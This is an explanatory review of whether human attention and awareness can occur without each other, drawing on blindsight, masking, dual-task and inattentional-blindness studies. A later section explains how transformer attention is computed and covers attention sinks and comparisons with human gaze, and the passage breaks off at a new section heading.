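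*Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (2025) uses "conscious awareness" in the access sense. Lavie, Beck and Konstantinou (2014) combine the two senses in *Blinded by the load*, defining awareness as the experience related to perception that is accessible for report.

Researchers have to rely on what people report or choose, and both depend on access. This is a problem in experiments on very brief visual memory, where researchers flash several rows of letters and point out one row after the letters have gone. As Baier, Goller and Ansorge (2020) recount in *Awareness and Stimulus-Driven Spatial Attention as Independent Processes*, people recall a larger share of that row than of the whole display when asked to report everything. Information about all the rows must therefore have survived briefly. Some researchers conclude that people had experienced all the letters but could move only a few into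 working memory. This is difficult to check, because any question about the other letters would again test access.

Many experiments use a simple operational definition. Van Boxtel, Tsuchiya and Koch (2010), in *Consciousness and attention*, count a person as conscious of a stimulus if the person can see it or at least one of its attributes.

### Koch and Tsuchiya's fourfold table

Koch and Tsuchiya argue that attention and consciousness can't be the same process because they have different functions. Attention selects a small part of the available information. Consciousness, they suggest, summarizes the state of the person and the surroundings and makes the summary available for planning. The argument depends on this account of what consciousness is for, which they present as a surmise, so the experiments are better evidence that the two processes differ.

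They sort visual processes by whether each one needs top-down attention and whether it makes the person conscious of something. The table gives some of their examples.

| | May not produce awareness | Produces awareness |
|---|---|---|
| **Top-down attention not needed** | Forming an afterimage; visual responses within 120 milliseconds; highly practised movements | Getting the gist of a scene; spotting an animal while busy with another task |
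| **Top-down attention needed** | Priming by hidden words; adaptation to hidden patterns | Noticing an unexpected, unfamiliar object; holding something in working memory |

There is little disagreement about the top-left and bottom-right cells, because they fit the view that attention and awareness go together. The bottom-left cell contains cases of attention without awareness. If any of these are genuine, attention is not sufficient for awareness. The top-right cell contains cases of awareness without top-down attention, and a genuine one would show that awareness does not require such attention. A double dissociation, in which each occurs without the other, requires genuine cases in both of these cells.

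### Attention without awareness

Some of the evidence comes from a patient known as GY, who had blindsight. Brain damage had left him unable to see consciously in part of his visual field, but he could still respond to some things there. Koch and Tsuchiya report that a cue made GY faster at detecting targets in his blind area, as it would for a sighted person, even when the cue was also in the blind area.

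Researchers can produce something similar in people with normal vision. In one method, called masking, they show a word very briefly, with other patterns immediately before and after it, so that people don't see the word. A masked word can still change how fast people respond to the next word, an effect called priming. In an experiment by Naccache and colleagues, this happened only if people were paying attention when the two words appeared. Attention therefore affected how the brain processed a word that people didn't see.

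Another method is to show a still picture to one eye and rapidly changing patterns to the other, which can keep the person from seeing the picture. Jiang and colleagues hid pictures of nudes this way and found that the pictures still drew attention. For heterosexual participants, only nudes of the opposite sex attracted attention, so the brain must have extracted quite specific information from pictures the person couldn't see.

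A stimulus that people can't make out may even distract them more than an obvious one. Van Boxtel and colleagues describe an experiment by Tsushima and colleagues, who surrounded a central task with moving dots. When so few dots moved together that people couldn't tell the direction, the dots disrupted the task more than clearly moving dots did. Brain scans suggested that this was because the weak motion didn't activate a frontal region that presumably suppresses distractions, so activity in the brain's motion area was stronger.

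Most of these experiments varied attention while keeping the stimulus invisible. Van den Bussche and colleagues varied both. A prime could call for the same response as the next stimulus or for the opposite one. An invisible prime had no effect unless people were attending to it, in which case it made them faster when the two responses matched. A visible prime they weren't attending to made them slower when the responses conflicted. This difference would be hard to explain if attention and visibility were a single process.

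### Mole's objection

In *Attention in the absence of consciousness?*, the philosopher Christopher Mole (2008) accepts most of these findings but disputes the conclusion Koch and Tsuchiya draw from them. Nobody denies that people can attend to a thing or place without experiencing some of its properties, or some of the objects there. Koch and Tsuchiya need the stronger claim that people can attend to a thing without experiencing the thing itself. Mole thinks their evidence supports only the weaker claim.

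His example is the blind spot, the part of the retina that has no receptors. People can find it by closing one eye and watching a dot disappear at a certain position. They are still attending to the place where the dot was, and they experience that place as empty. They are not conscious of the dot, but they aren't attending to it either, because no information about it reaches the brain. Similarly, someone whose attention speeds up the processing of a masked word may be attending to the visible location or the moment in which the word occurs, rather than to the word itself.

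Mole acknowledges that the masked word differs from the dot, since the brain does process the word. In their reply, Koch and Tsuchiya complain that he never explains what he means by "that very thing", and maintain that people can attend to completely invisible objects. The disagreement depends partly on what counts as attending to an object. The experiments show attention to unseen objects if it is enough that attention changes how the brain processes the object, but most of the experiments don't show it if the person has to pick out the object itself.

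The evidence available by 2010 gave Mole some support. Van Boxtel and colleagues found studies in which attention to a place, a moment or a feature increased priming by invisible stimuli, but none in which attention to an object did. They suggested that attention to objects may be very hard to separate from consciousness.

Mole's distinction also limits what a newer study can show. In *Reflexive attention can be driven by monocular cues without conscious access* (Fuentes and Valle-Inclán, 2026), people looked through a device that shows each eye a different image. A small square appeared to one eye, and then the letter H appeared to the same eye or the other one. Participants saw both in the same central position and couldn't tell which eye had received them. Across three experiments with 48 people in total, they detected the letter 7 to 13 milliseconds faster when it came to the same eye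 as the square, provided it appeared 100 milliseconds later.

The effect is small but recurred in all three experiments. However, participants could see the square and were unaware only of which eye it had reached. Their attention followed a property they didn't experience, which Mole accepts can happen. The patient GY is a better case against Mole, because GY saw neither the cue nor the target. Mole could still reply that GY was attending to a region of space, though it's less clear that GY experienced that region at all.

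Despite this objection, most researchers now accept that attention can select information without making the person aware of it. Many of them also think that awareness always requires attention. The safest statement of the finding is that attention to a place or feature can change how the brain processes something the person doesn't see.

### Awareness with little attention

The main evidence for the opposite case, awareness without attention, comes from dual tasks. Participants do a demanding task at the centre of a screen, such as judging whether one of several rotated letters differs from the others, while an image appears briefly to one side. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, people could tell whether a natural scene contained an animal, and did so about as well as when they had no central task. But they couldn't tell a disc that was red on the left and green on the right from one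 with the colours reversed.

This contrast is surprising because the discs seem simpler. A computer program could tell them apart by checking the colour at a single point, whereas animals vary widely in shape and position. Later experiments found that people could also judge whether a face at the side was male or female, but that rotated letters there were as hard as the discs. Koch and Tsuchiya add that participants were often confident of their answers and had the impression of seeing the image, though indistinctly.

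Van Boxtel and colleagues discuss an objection by the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who suggests that faces and natural scenes draw more attention than coloured discs. They reply that the central task is very sensitive to any loss of attention, so people should have done worse on the letters if the scenes had drawn some away, but they didn't. This reply assumes that both tasks use the same limited supply of attention. Experiments in which people track several moving objects cast some doubt on that assumption, because the left and right halves of the visual field seem to have separate supplies.

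Even if the reply succeeds, people might perform well without awareness, as in blindsight. Participants' impression that they saw the scenes is evidence against this, but van Boxtel and colleagues thought the question needed more research. They also conceded that nobody had an objective way to establish that attention was completely absent. Dual tasks may leave people a little attention, which may be enough to recognize an animal.

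A recent experiment supports the suspicion that recognizing a scene takes some attention. Kumar and Srinivasan (2026), in *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load*, asked people to find an X or an N in a ring of letters and to say whether the scene behind the letters was indoors or outdoors. The other letters were all O's in the easy version and a mixture in the hard one. Among the 25 people in the first analysis, scene accuracy was 79.4% with the easy letter task and 76.9% with the hard one. Accuracy fell by a similar amount in a second experiment with 37 people, from 79.7% to 76.6%.

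If recognizing a scene required no attention, the letters shouldn't have mattered. But accuracy dropped by only about three percentage points and stayed far above the 50% expected from guessing. Kumar and Srinivasan also made the scenes faint or noisy, which may have produced a drop that wouldn't appear with clear pictures. The result weakens the claim that recognizing scenes requires no attention, but it doesn't show that awareness would disappear without attention, because they never removed attention entirely.

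People rated on a four-point scale how clearly they had seen each scene. As the researchers increased the contrast, these ratings rose more gradually during the hard letter task than during the easy one. Limited attention seemed to leave people with more intermediate experiences, such as a brief glimpse.

### Whether attention is necessary

Cohen, Cavanagh, Chun and Nakayama (2012) reviewed the evidence in *The attentional requirements of consciousness* and concluded that attention is necessary for awareness but not sufficient. On this view, the experiments with hidden words and pictures are sound, but the people who spotted animals must have had some attention left over. Cohen and colleagues listed four kinds of task where withdrawing attention can eliminate conscious perception. They argued that if something disappears from awareness in any of these tasks, awareness of it requires attention.

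Tsuchiya, Block and Koch (2012), in *Top-down attention and consciousness*, replied that each of the four tasks changes other aspects of how the brain processes the stimulus as well as attention, and those other changes might be why the stimulus disappears. They said they had only ever claimed that people can be aware of some things in the near absence of top-down attention. They thought it impossible to separate stimulus-driven attention from consciousness, because a stronger stimulus both attracts more attention and is easier to see.

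They also have a theoretical reason to doubt that top-down attention is always necessary. In a cluttered scene, nearby objects compete for the same neurons, and attention resolves the competition by strengthening the response to one object over the others. A single bar on an empty screen has no competitors, so there would be nothing for attention to resolve. The argument is plausible, but it depends on their account of what attention is for. It also doesn't rule out that people spread some attention over the whole screen, as Tsuchiya and colleagues acknowledge.

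Each side can therefore explain away the other's results. Cohen and colleagues can say that people who remain aware during a distracting task still had some attention left, while Tsuchiya and colleagues can say that a task that stops people being aware did more than remove attention. To avoid this problem, Tsuchiya and colleagues proposed switching off the connections that carry top-down signals to an animal's visual cortex, then testing whether it could still respond sensibly to what it was shown. But in 2007 Koch and Tsuchiya had imagined nearly the same experiment and predicted that a monkey would succeed without conscious perception. If that prediction is right, an animal's success wouldn't show that it was aware.

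Some researchers avoid having to remove attention completely by testing whether attention and visibility have opposite effects. After staring at a coloured patch, people briefly see an afterimage when they look away. Van Boxtel and colleagues report that attending to the patch makes the afterimage fade sooner, whereas being able to see the patch makes it last longer, at least when the pattern is coarse. This is good evidence that attention and awareness are distinct processes. But distinct processes can still depend on each other, so the finding doesn't show that awareness ever occurs without attention.

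### Missing the gorilla

The best-known evidence that awareness requires attention is inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something obvious because they are attending to something else. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, participants counted basketball passes in a video while a woman in a gorilla suit walked through the scene. About half said afterwards that they had noticed nothing unusual. Several theories of consciousness, including attention schema theory, draw on results like this.

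These studies usually rely on people's answer to a question such as "Did you notice anything unusual?" In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) suspected that some people say no even though they saw something, perhaps because they are unsure what they saw, doubt that it counts as unusual, or worry that saying yes would reveal they had neglected their task. The researchers ran five online experiments with about 25,000 participants.

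In the first experiment, people judged which arm of a briefly shown cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared near the left or right edge at the same time as the cross. Of the 374 people in the analysis, 107 (28.6%) said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told everyone that there had been a red line and asked which side it was on. Of the 107 who had said they noticed nothing, 63.6% chose the correct side, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

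The third experiment repeated this with more people and asked how confident they were. Even the 204 participants who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing located the line more often than chance. In the fourth and fifth experiments, participants counted how often moving squares bounced off the edges of the display while an extra shape crossed it for five seconds. Those who denied noticing the shape still did slightly better than chance when they had to name its colour and form, but not when they had to say which side it had been on.

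### Sensitivity and criterion

Nartker and colleagues used signal detection theory to find out whether people were reluctant to say yes. The theory assumes that a person has some amount of evidence that an object appeared, and says yes if that amount exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Because perception is noisy, people can have some evidence even when nothing was there. An object raises the amount on average, but the amounts with and without an object overlap, so every criterion leads to some errors. A person with a higher criterion makes fewer false alarms but misses more objects.

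The theory separates how well someone can tell the two situations apart from how willing they are to say yes. Let H be the hit rate, the share of people who say yes when there was an object, and F the false-alarm rate, the share who say yes when there wasn't. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F), and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average evidence with an object and the average without one. It is 0 if the person can't tell the difference. The value c is the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means the person leans towards saying no.

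Earlier studies couldn't calculate these values because they had no false-alarm rate. Nartker and colleagues obtained one by showing some people no extra object and asking the same question. In the fifth experiment, 71% of those who had an object on their screen said yes, as did about 7% of those who had none. After a small standard correction, H is 0.71 and F is 0.073, so z(H) is 0.55 and z(F) is −1.45. Therefore

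d′ = 0.55 + 1.45 = 2.0, and c = −½ (0.55 − 1.45) = 0.45.

People were quite good at telling whether an object had appeared, but they leaned towards saying no. The formulas also imply that, with the same sensitivity but a criterion at the midpoint, about 84% of people would have said yes when there was an object and about 16% when there was none. The share who appeared to be blind to the object would then have fallen from 29% to 16%, although nobody would have seen any better.

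### What the correct guesses mean

Each participant could have only one surprise trial, since anyone who has answered the question will expect another object. Nartker and colleagues therefore pooled everyone's answers as though they came from one observer, a "super subject". This makes the result hard to apply to individuals. A group could score 63.6% if everyone saw the red line faintly, or if 27% saw it well and the rest saw nothing and guessed.

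An anonymous reviewer made a similar calculation in a report that eLife published with Nartker and colleagues' article. Of the 107 people in the first experiment who denied noticing anything, 68 chose the correct side and 39 the wrong one. If 39 people guessed wrongly, about 39 others probably guessed correctly by luck, which leaves 29 who had some information. Counting these 29 as having noticed the line lowers the rate of inattentional blindness from 28.6% to 20.9%. The reviewer's corrections for the fifth experiment were smaller, at most about three percentage points. Inattentional blindness would then be real but slightly less common than people thought.

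Nartker and colleagues reject this calculation because it sorts people into those who saw the line and those who didn't. They think awareness comes in degrees and that inattention weakens it without removing it. The pooled results can't show which account is right. Kumar and Srinivasan's ratings suggest that people do have intermediate experiences when attention is scarce, but those participants knew that a scene would appear, whereas people in the gorilla experiment didn't expect a gorilla.

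The same reviewer doubted the result for the 204 highly confident people. Eighteen of them were also highly confident about which side the line was on, which suggests that some had misunderstood the scale. Fourteen of these 18 chose the correct side, and the reviewer thought that without those 14 the group would probably be at chance. But removing only the correct answers would bias the result. A rough calculation from the published d′ suggests that if all 18 were removed, about 58% of the remaining 186 would be correct, which is close to the limit of what luck could explain. This finding is therefore less secure than the one for the whole group.

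The reviewer also regretted that the experiments had no final trial in which people could give the extra object their full attention. Without one, it's hard to know how many people missed the object because they were attending to something else and how many would have missed it anyway.

A second reviewer questioned whether a correct guess shows awareness. People shown a masked word also do better than chance at guessing what it was, and most psychologists don't conclude that they saw it. Nartker and colleagues reply that when people deliberately and correctly describe a stimulus, we should presume they were conscious of it unless there's a good reason to think otherwise. They call this interpretation tentative and secondary to their main finding that people retain some sensitivity to what they deny noticing.

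This caution seems right. Signal detection theory can show that someone's answers carry information about a stimulus and that the person is reluctant to say yes. It can't show whether the information was conscious, because GY's responses would also produce a d′ above zero. Nartker and colleagues have weakened the argument that inattentional blindness shows awareness requires attention, since a person's "no" is not good evidence that they saw nothing. But they haven't shown that awareness can occur without attention, because people who located the line may have been unaware of it or may have paid it a little attention.

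### The remaining dispute

There is also evidence that attention matters for awareness when people know what might appear. Macdonald and Lavie asked people to search for a letter and also to watch for a squiggle at the side of the screen. In some versions, participants reported the squiggle before the letter, so they had little time to forget it. Lavie and colleagues report that d′ for the squiggle was lower when the letter search was hard. A more cautious criterion can't explain this, because d′ doesn't depend on the criterion. The researchers called the effect "load-induced blindness", but that name is too strong because, as Van Boxtel and colleagues point out, d′ was still above 1, so people often did see the squiggle.

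Lavie and colleagues think that much of the controversy comes from two meanings of "attention". If it means the priorities a person sets, then people are often aware of things without attending to them, as when a new email distracts someone who is trying to read. If it means the use of the brain's limited capacity for perception, then the email gets some attention too. In their theory, the brain automatically uses all of this capacity, so when a task is easy, the spare capacity goes to things the person would rather ignore. They hold that attention in this second sense is necessary for awareness but not sufficient for it.

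The second meaning makes the claim harder to test. If researchers treat a person's awareness of a distractor as proof that some capacity was left for it, no experiment could find awareness without attention. Lavie and colleagues partly avoid this problem because their theory predicts in advance that harder tasks will reduce awareness of other things, and experiments have repeatedly confirmed this. But these results show only that awareness declines as capacity runs out, not that it would disappear if people had no capacity to spare.

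Researchers still disagree about how attention relates to consciousness. *Fronto-parietal networks shape human conscious report through attention gain and reorienting* (2023) concludes from earlier studies that top-down attention plays little part in conscious perception, while stimulus-driven attention is necessary but not sufficient. *Conscious experience and emotion* (2026) argues that consciousness always requires attention, and that those who disagree have confused attention with the mechanisms that control it. *Retro-cue alerting effects on conscious perception across different levels of target visibility* (2026) notes that some researchers still regard attention as a gateway to consciousness, but treats orienting to a place, resolving conflicts and staying alert as separate systems, each with its own links to conscious perception.

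As of 2026, researchers broadly agree that attention can occur without awareness, at least when it is directed at a place or a feature. They do not broadly agree that awareness can occur without attention, so the double dissociation remains unproven. The experiments with animals and faces support awareness without much top-down attention fairly well, but there is no similarly good evidence for awareness without any attention at all. To get it, researchers would first need a way to tell when a person has no attention left.

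## What transformer attention computes and how it differs from human attention

Like human attention, transformer attention gives some information more influence than the rest. But a transformer doesn't have to leave most of its input unprocessed, and it runs hundreds or thousands of attention calculations on the same text. Many of these calculations give most of their weight to a token that contributes almost nothing.

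### How the name arose

The term "attention" comes from machine translation. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau and his colleagues, among them Yoshua Bengio, were working on neural networks that translate sentences. Earlier networks compressed the source sentence into a single vector, which worked poorly for long sentences. Bahdanau's network kept a vector for each source word and, before producing each new word, computed how much weight to give each vector. The idea came from how translators look back and forth between two texts. Bahdanau called the design RNNSearch, after the recurrent neural networks it used. Bengio added the word "attention" in a late edit of the paper's conclusion.

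The researchers therefore applied the word to a design they already had, and did not test in the paper whether it worked like human attention. Xu and colleagues went further with the comparison in a 2015 paper on image captioning, where they justified their attention module by referring to the human visual system, as Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023) note in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, which dropped the recurrent network and kept the attention.

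### The calculation

An attention block contains several heads, which all perform the same calculation with different learned weights. Zhao, Xu and Gao (2024), in *From Cognition to Computation*, explain the formula for one head:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V.

Let X be a table of numbers with one row for each token's vector. The head multiplies X by three matrices learned in training to get Q, K and V. Each token has a row in all three, called its query, key and value. QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens, which is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. To compute it, the head multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the products. Longer lists tend to produce larger scores, so the head divides each score by √d, where d is the length of each list. This makes training more stable.

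Softmax turns the scores for one token into attention weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. The head then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the products. In models that generate text, a mask removes the scores for later tokens, so each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it.

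Suppose a head is updating the third token of a text, and its scores for the three tokens are 3.0, 1.33 and 0.23. Raising e to each score gives about 20.09, 3.78 and 1.26, which add up to 25.13. Dividing each result by this sum gives weights of about 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. How much each token contributes also depends on the length of its value vector.

| Token | Score | Weight | Length of value | Weight × length |
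|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Second | 1.33 | 0.15 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Third | 0.23 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |

The first token has 80% of the weight but only about a tenth of the summed lengths in the last column, while the second has 15% of the weight and about three quarters of the summed lengths. These lengths are a rough guide to influence, because the vectors may point in different directions and partly cancel. Even so, someone who looked only at the weights would pick the wrong token as the main source of the update.

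The block then joins the outputs of all its heads, multiplies them by another learned matrix and adds the result to the token's vector. Zhao and colleagues compare queries to questions and keys to places where the transformer looks up the answers. The comparison helps readers remember which part does what, but each score is only a sum of products, and training determines what a high score indicates.

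### Attention sinks

Real models contain many heads like the one in the example. The first token of a text is often a special marker that only signals the start, and it tends to receive far more weight than its content would justify. Such a token is called an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, report that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt goes to the first token in Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model. In their detailed measurements, 78% of the model's 16,128 heads gave the first token an average weight of more than 0.8, which implies that it received at least 63% of the weight across all heads. In the smallest model of the same family, 46% of the heads passed that threshold of 0.8.

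A sink lets a head leave a token's vector almost unchanged. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the model Gemma 7B that gives a large weight to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise gives most of the weight to the start marker. In the example they plotted, the apostrophe had the longest value vector and the start marker had the shortest, so the head changes a token's vector considerably when the token follows an apostrophe and hardly at all otherwise.

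Barbero and colleagues think models benefit from this because each layer's attention mixes the tokens' vectors, and too much mixing would make them all alike. To test this, they changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread through Gemma 7B. It spread much further when they removed the start marker. They also trained small models on passages of different lengths. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on passages of 128 tokens and much more common in those trained on longer passages, which have more tokens to mix.

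Removing the start marker eliminated the sink and made the model's predictions far worse, but the model had been trained only on text that began with the marker, so this doesn't show that the marker itself is essential. When Barbero and colleagues trained a model without a fixed marker, it used whatever token came first as its sink and predicted text equally well.

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes the common explanation that sinks form because softmax makes the weights add up to 1 even when no token is relevant. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that this can make a sink unavoidable. In the task he analysed, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. It can't output zero by giving every token a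 weight of zero. It could shrink the values of all ordinary tokens to almost nothing, but then it would have nothing to average at the trigger. A model with a single attention layer therefore has to put nearly all the weight on the start marker whenever there is no trigger. For models with more layers, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. Ran-Milo also showed that a kind of attention whose weights needn't add up to 1 can do the task without a sink.

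This proof concerns one artificial task, and language models can do without sinks if their design gives them another way to reduce a head's output. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and changed one design choice at a time. When they added a gate that could directly reduce each head's output, sinks nearly disappeared and the model predicted text almost as well. Shortening each head's queries and keys from 128 numbers to 8 also made sinks rare, though that model predicted text less well.

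A sink's content may not affect the weight it receives. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that the first token received an average weight of 0.56 from later tokens in most layers of that model. When they erased the first token's content, the weight stayed at 0.56. When they kept its content but gave it the second token's position code, the weight fell to 0.02. They traced the sink to three interacting parts of GPT-2, but other models that lack one or another of these parts also have sinks, so different designs must produce them in different ways.

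However, a head that gives heavy weight to a token with no obvious meaning can still contribute to the computation. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) studied vision transformers, which divide an image into small squares called patches and treat each patch as a token. Some sinks had values close to zero, as in the apostrophe head. Others had values of ordinary length, and the head added nearly the same vector to every token, which can spread information about the whole image. The two kinds look alike in a map of attention weights. Su and colleagues define a sink by the mismatch between its weight and its content, so they wouldn't count the second kind as sinks if they carry useful information.

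This differs sharply from human attention, in which the selected information is by definition what the brain processes further. It is also one reason researchers dispute whether attention weights explain a model's output.

### Capacity, goals, time and parallel heads

Zhao and colleagues point out that a transformer with enough computing power, unlike a person, can process all parts of its input in parallel. They see its attention as a way of relating tokens to their context, not as a way of coping with limited processing capacity. Tokens do compete within a head, since one weight can rise only if others fall. But a token with a small weight in one head may have a large weight in another, and the feed-forward blocks still process its vector, whereas an unattended voice at a party misses out on further processing.

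Human attention can also follow a person's goals. In a transformer, the matrices that produce the queries and keys are learned from data and stay fixed after training, but the attention weights also depend on the current text, which may contain an instruction. A request to find the dates in a contract can therefore change which tokens get weight. Zhao and colleagues say that attention in transformers depends entirely on what the model learned from data, but this is true only of the matrices. *From generative AI to the brain* (Gros, 2025) points out that neuroscientists usually study how top-down signals affect the early stages of vision separately from how the brain generates those signals. A transformer has no such division, because the same network, trained as a whole, produces the queries and uses the results.

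People also shift their attention from one thing to another and can return to the first. A transformer computes the attention weights in each layer once for a given token and doesn't revise them, though when generating text it computes a new set for the next token. Gros observes that the tokens a transformer draws on represent its past states, so its attention works across time and partly resembles working memory. Working memory may be a better comparison for a language model than a moving gaze, since using a name from three paragraphs earlier is more like remembering it than looking at it.

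Finally, a transformer computes attention separately in each head, so it has no single focus. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with 128 heads in each, and the same token can have a weight of 0.9 in one head and almost none in another. Psychologists disagree about how many things people can attend to at once, but nobody proposes thousands of independent selections. A claim that a model "attended to" a word is therefore incomplete without the layer and head, or an explanation of how the researchers combined them.

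### The case for calling it grouping

Mehrani and Tsotsos went further and argued that "attention" is the wrong name for what vision transformers do. Their first argument starts from the dot product in the attention formula, which can measure how similar two vectors are. They take a high score to mean that two tokens have similar representations. Each token's vector then moves towards those of similar tokens, which produces groups. They compare this to the grouping principles of Gestalt psychology, by which people see a row of red dots among blue ones as a unit.

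This argument is weaker than it looks, because the head compares one token's query with another's key, which different matrices produce, rather than comparing the tokens' vectors directly. Training can make these matrices match similar tokens or very different ones, such as a verb and its subject. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular head groups tokens by similarity.

Mehrani and Tsotsos tested several families of vision transformer on images containing four rows of shapes. The rows alternated between two groups that differed in one respect, such as hue, orientation or size. The researchers recorded the output of each attention block, which consists of many channels, each with one number per location. For every channel they computed a grouping index,

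GI = |A₁ − A₂| / (A₁ + A₂),

where A₁ and A₂ are the average outputs for the two groups. If these are 0.6 and 0.4, the index is 0.2. In one standard model, the mean index was above 0.2 in every layer for every feature, and above 0.6 for hue in the first layer. The other models had indices clearly above zero in nearly all layers. The contrast between shapes and background declined in later layers of the standard model, which suggests that the network was mixing the two.

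The results show that the output of the attention blocks distinguishes the groups, but not that attention created the distinction. The vectors entering a block already contain information about colour, so the output could differ between red and blue shapes even if the block grouped nothing. Comparing each block's output with its input would help separate these possibilities. Because the index can't be negative, random differences between the groups would also push its average above zero.

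The second experiment tested whether the attention blocks highlight an item that differs from those around it, as stimulus-driven attention does in people. Mehrani and Tsotsos used 2,514 artificial images with one odd item in a 7-by-7 grid, and 2,001 photographs in which one object stood out from others of its kind. They averaged the channels of each attention block into a single map and checked whether its highest point was on the odd item. If it wasn't, they covered that point and checked the next highest. For the standard model, random guessing would find the item within 15 attempts in about 6% of the artificial images and within 100 attempts in about 40%. Most models' attention maps did no better than chance. In the photographs, nearly every model gave the other objects higher values than the odd one.

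This is good evidence that these attention blocks don't automatically highlight what people find conspicuous. It is weaker evidence on whether the networks detect the odd item at all, because averaging the channels would hide an item that stood out in only a few of them. The item stood out more often in maps made after the network had added each block's output back to the tokens' vectors. Most of these networks had also been trained to classify images, a task that may not reward finding the odd one out.

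Training seems to matter a good deal. Mehrani and Tsotsos noticed that differently trained versions of one model produced vastly different maps. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Yamamoto and colleagues in which a vision transformer's attention resembled human gaze when the network had learned without labels, but not when the same architecture had learned to classify images.

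Mehrani and Tsotsos also object that information in a vision transformer flows only from earlier layers to later ones, with no equivalent of the brain's top-down signals. They conclude that a vision transformer could at best implement the stimulus-driven part of human attention, and that their second experiment shows it doesn't do that either.

### Comparisons with human gaze

One argument for the name is that both kinds of attention give some information more influence than the rest. Zhao and colleagues compare softmax weights to psychologist Anne Treisman's 1960s theory that the brain turns down unattended information without shutting it out completely. Similarly, a small weight reduces a token's influence within one head without removing it. This similarity is real but very general, and many researchers have looked for a closer one by comparing models' attention with where people look.

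In an unusually well-controlled comparison, Christian and colleagues trained four models to caption images, combining two ways of processing the image with two ways of generating the text. Two models generated text with a transformer, and the other two used a recurrent network with the kind of attention Bahdanau introduced. The researchers then recorded the eye movements of 49 people, who looked at 200 images and either described the scene or said what someone in it was paying attention to.

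The older kind of attention matched human gaze better than transformer attention did. Its maps reached 81% to 89% of the level of agreement between two people, while the transformers reached 47% to 74%, even though Christian and colleagues used the best-matching of 32 transformer heads. Two people didn't agree very closely either. Their average correlation was about 0.27 for one task and 0.25 for the other, so 89% of the human level is a correlation of only 0.22.

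The recurrent models, which matched human gaze better, were also less human in other respects. People concentrated on the equivalent of 18 to 26 of the 196 patches in an image, whereas the recurrent models spread their weight almost evenly over them. They could still score well because the researchers used a rank correlation, which depends on the order of the weights, not on how much they differ. The transformers' maps were more concentrated, and they changed more between the two tasks than people's gaze did. For the general descriptions, a 2006 model that measures only visual contrast matched gaze about as well as the best of the four. Christian and colleagues add that people have to explore an image to find out what it contains, while the models process all 196 patches at once.

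They also used the attention maps to predict brain activity in eight people looking at photographs. The predictions were worst for the parietal region, which many neuroscientists associate with the control of attention. This may be partly because the participants had to keep their eyes on the centre of the image.

Studies of large vision-language models, which accept both images and text, often report closer matches, but many of them measure something other than attention weights. In *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, Wang and Vallejo (2026) asked GPT-4o to predict where people would look in 33 scenes and compared its answers with the gaze of ten people. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) scores each part of an image by how much it contributes to the match between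 image and text. These scores predict, for example, that people will look at a cake after hearing the verb "eat". Both results may be useful for predicting gaze, but someone who read only the title of Wang and Vallejo's paper might wrongly take it as evidence about the attention mechanism.

*Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) compared where people looked in images with the points that two models, Qwen and Gemma, said they would examine. The study used 4,887 images that people had either searched for an object or viewed freely before a memory test, and it gave the models similar instructions. When the object was missing from the scene, Qwen's search points had an average correlation of 0.45 with the gaze of people searching and 0.19 with that of people viewing freely. With the memory instruction, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.48, respectively.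 Gemma's results were similar. Because the object was missing, the models must have used knowledge of where such objects usually are to choose their search points.

Zhang then made maps from the attention weights and found the same pattern, but more weakly. These maps required a lot of selection. For the search task, Zhang used 54 other images to choose the layers whose weights best matched human gaze, gave more influence to heads with concentrated weights, and removed two corners of the image that acted as sinks. For free viewing, no range of layers matched gaze, so Zhang used a single layer. Because Zhang chose the layers on separate images, the match is unlikely to be an accident. But the match shows only that some of a model's attention weights resemble human gaze after processing.

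In the search task, however, the order of Qwen's points matched the order of people's eye movements barely better than a random order did. Qwen often concluded that the object was missing and only then listed places where it might have been. A person searching a kitchen for a bottle needs to look in several places before concluding that it isn't there.

A resemblance to gaze also doesn't show that a model depends on the regions it weights. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that removing the sinks among a model's image tokens changed its attention map but barely changed its answers. In models with full attention, the weight went to the sink in the text rather than to the object in question. Researchers can also train a model to match gaze. In *Gaze-VLM* (2025), 42% of the ten most heavily weighted patches were in the area where people had looked, rising to 68%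 after training on gaze data. The model also did better at its tasks, so learning from gaze can be useful, but the initial 42% suggests that the attention mechanism doesn't produce a close match by itself.

### Models that generate text

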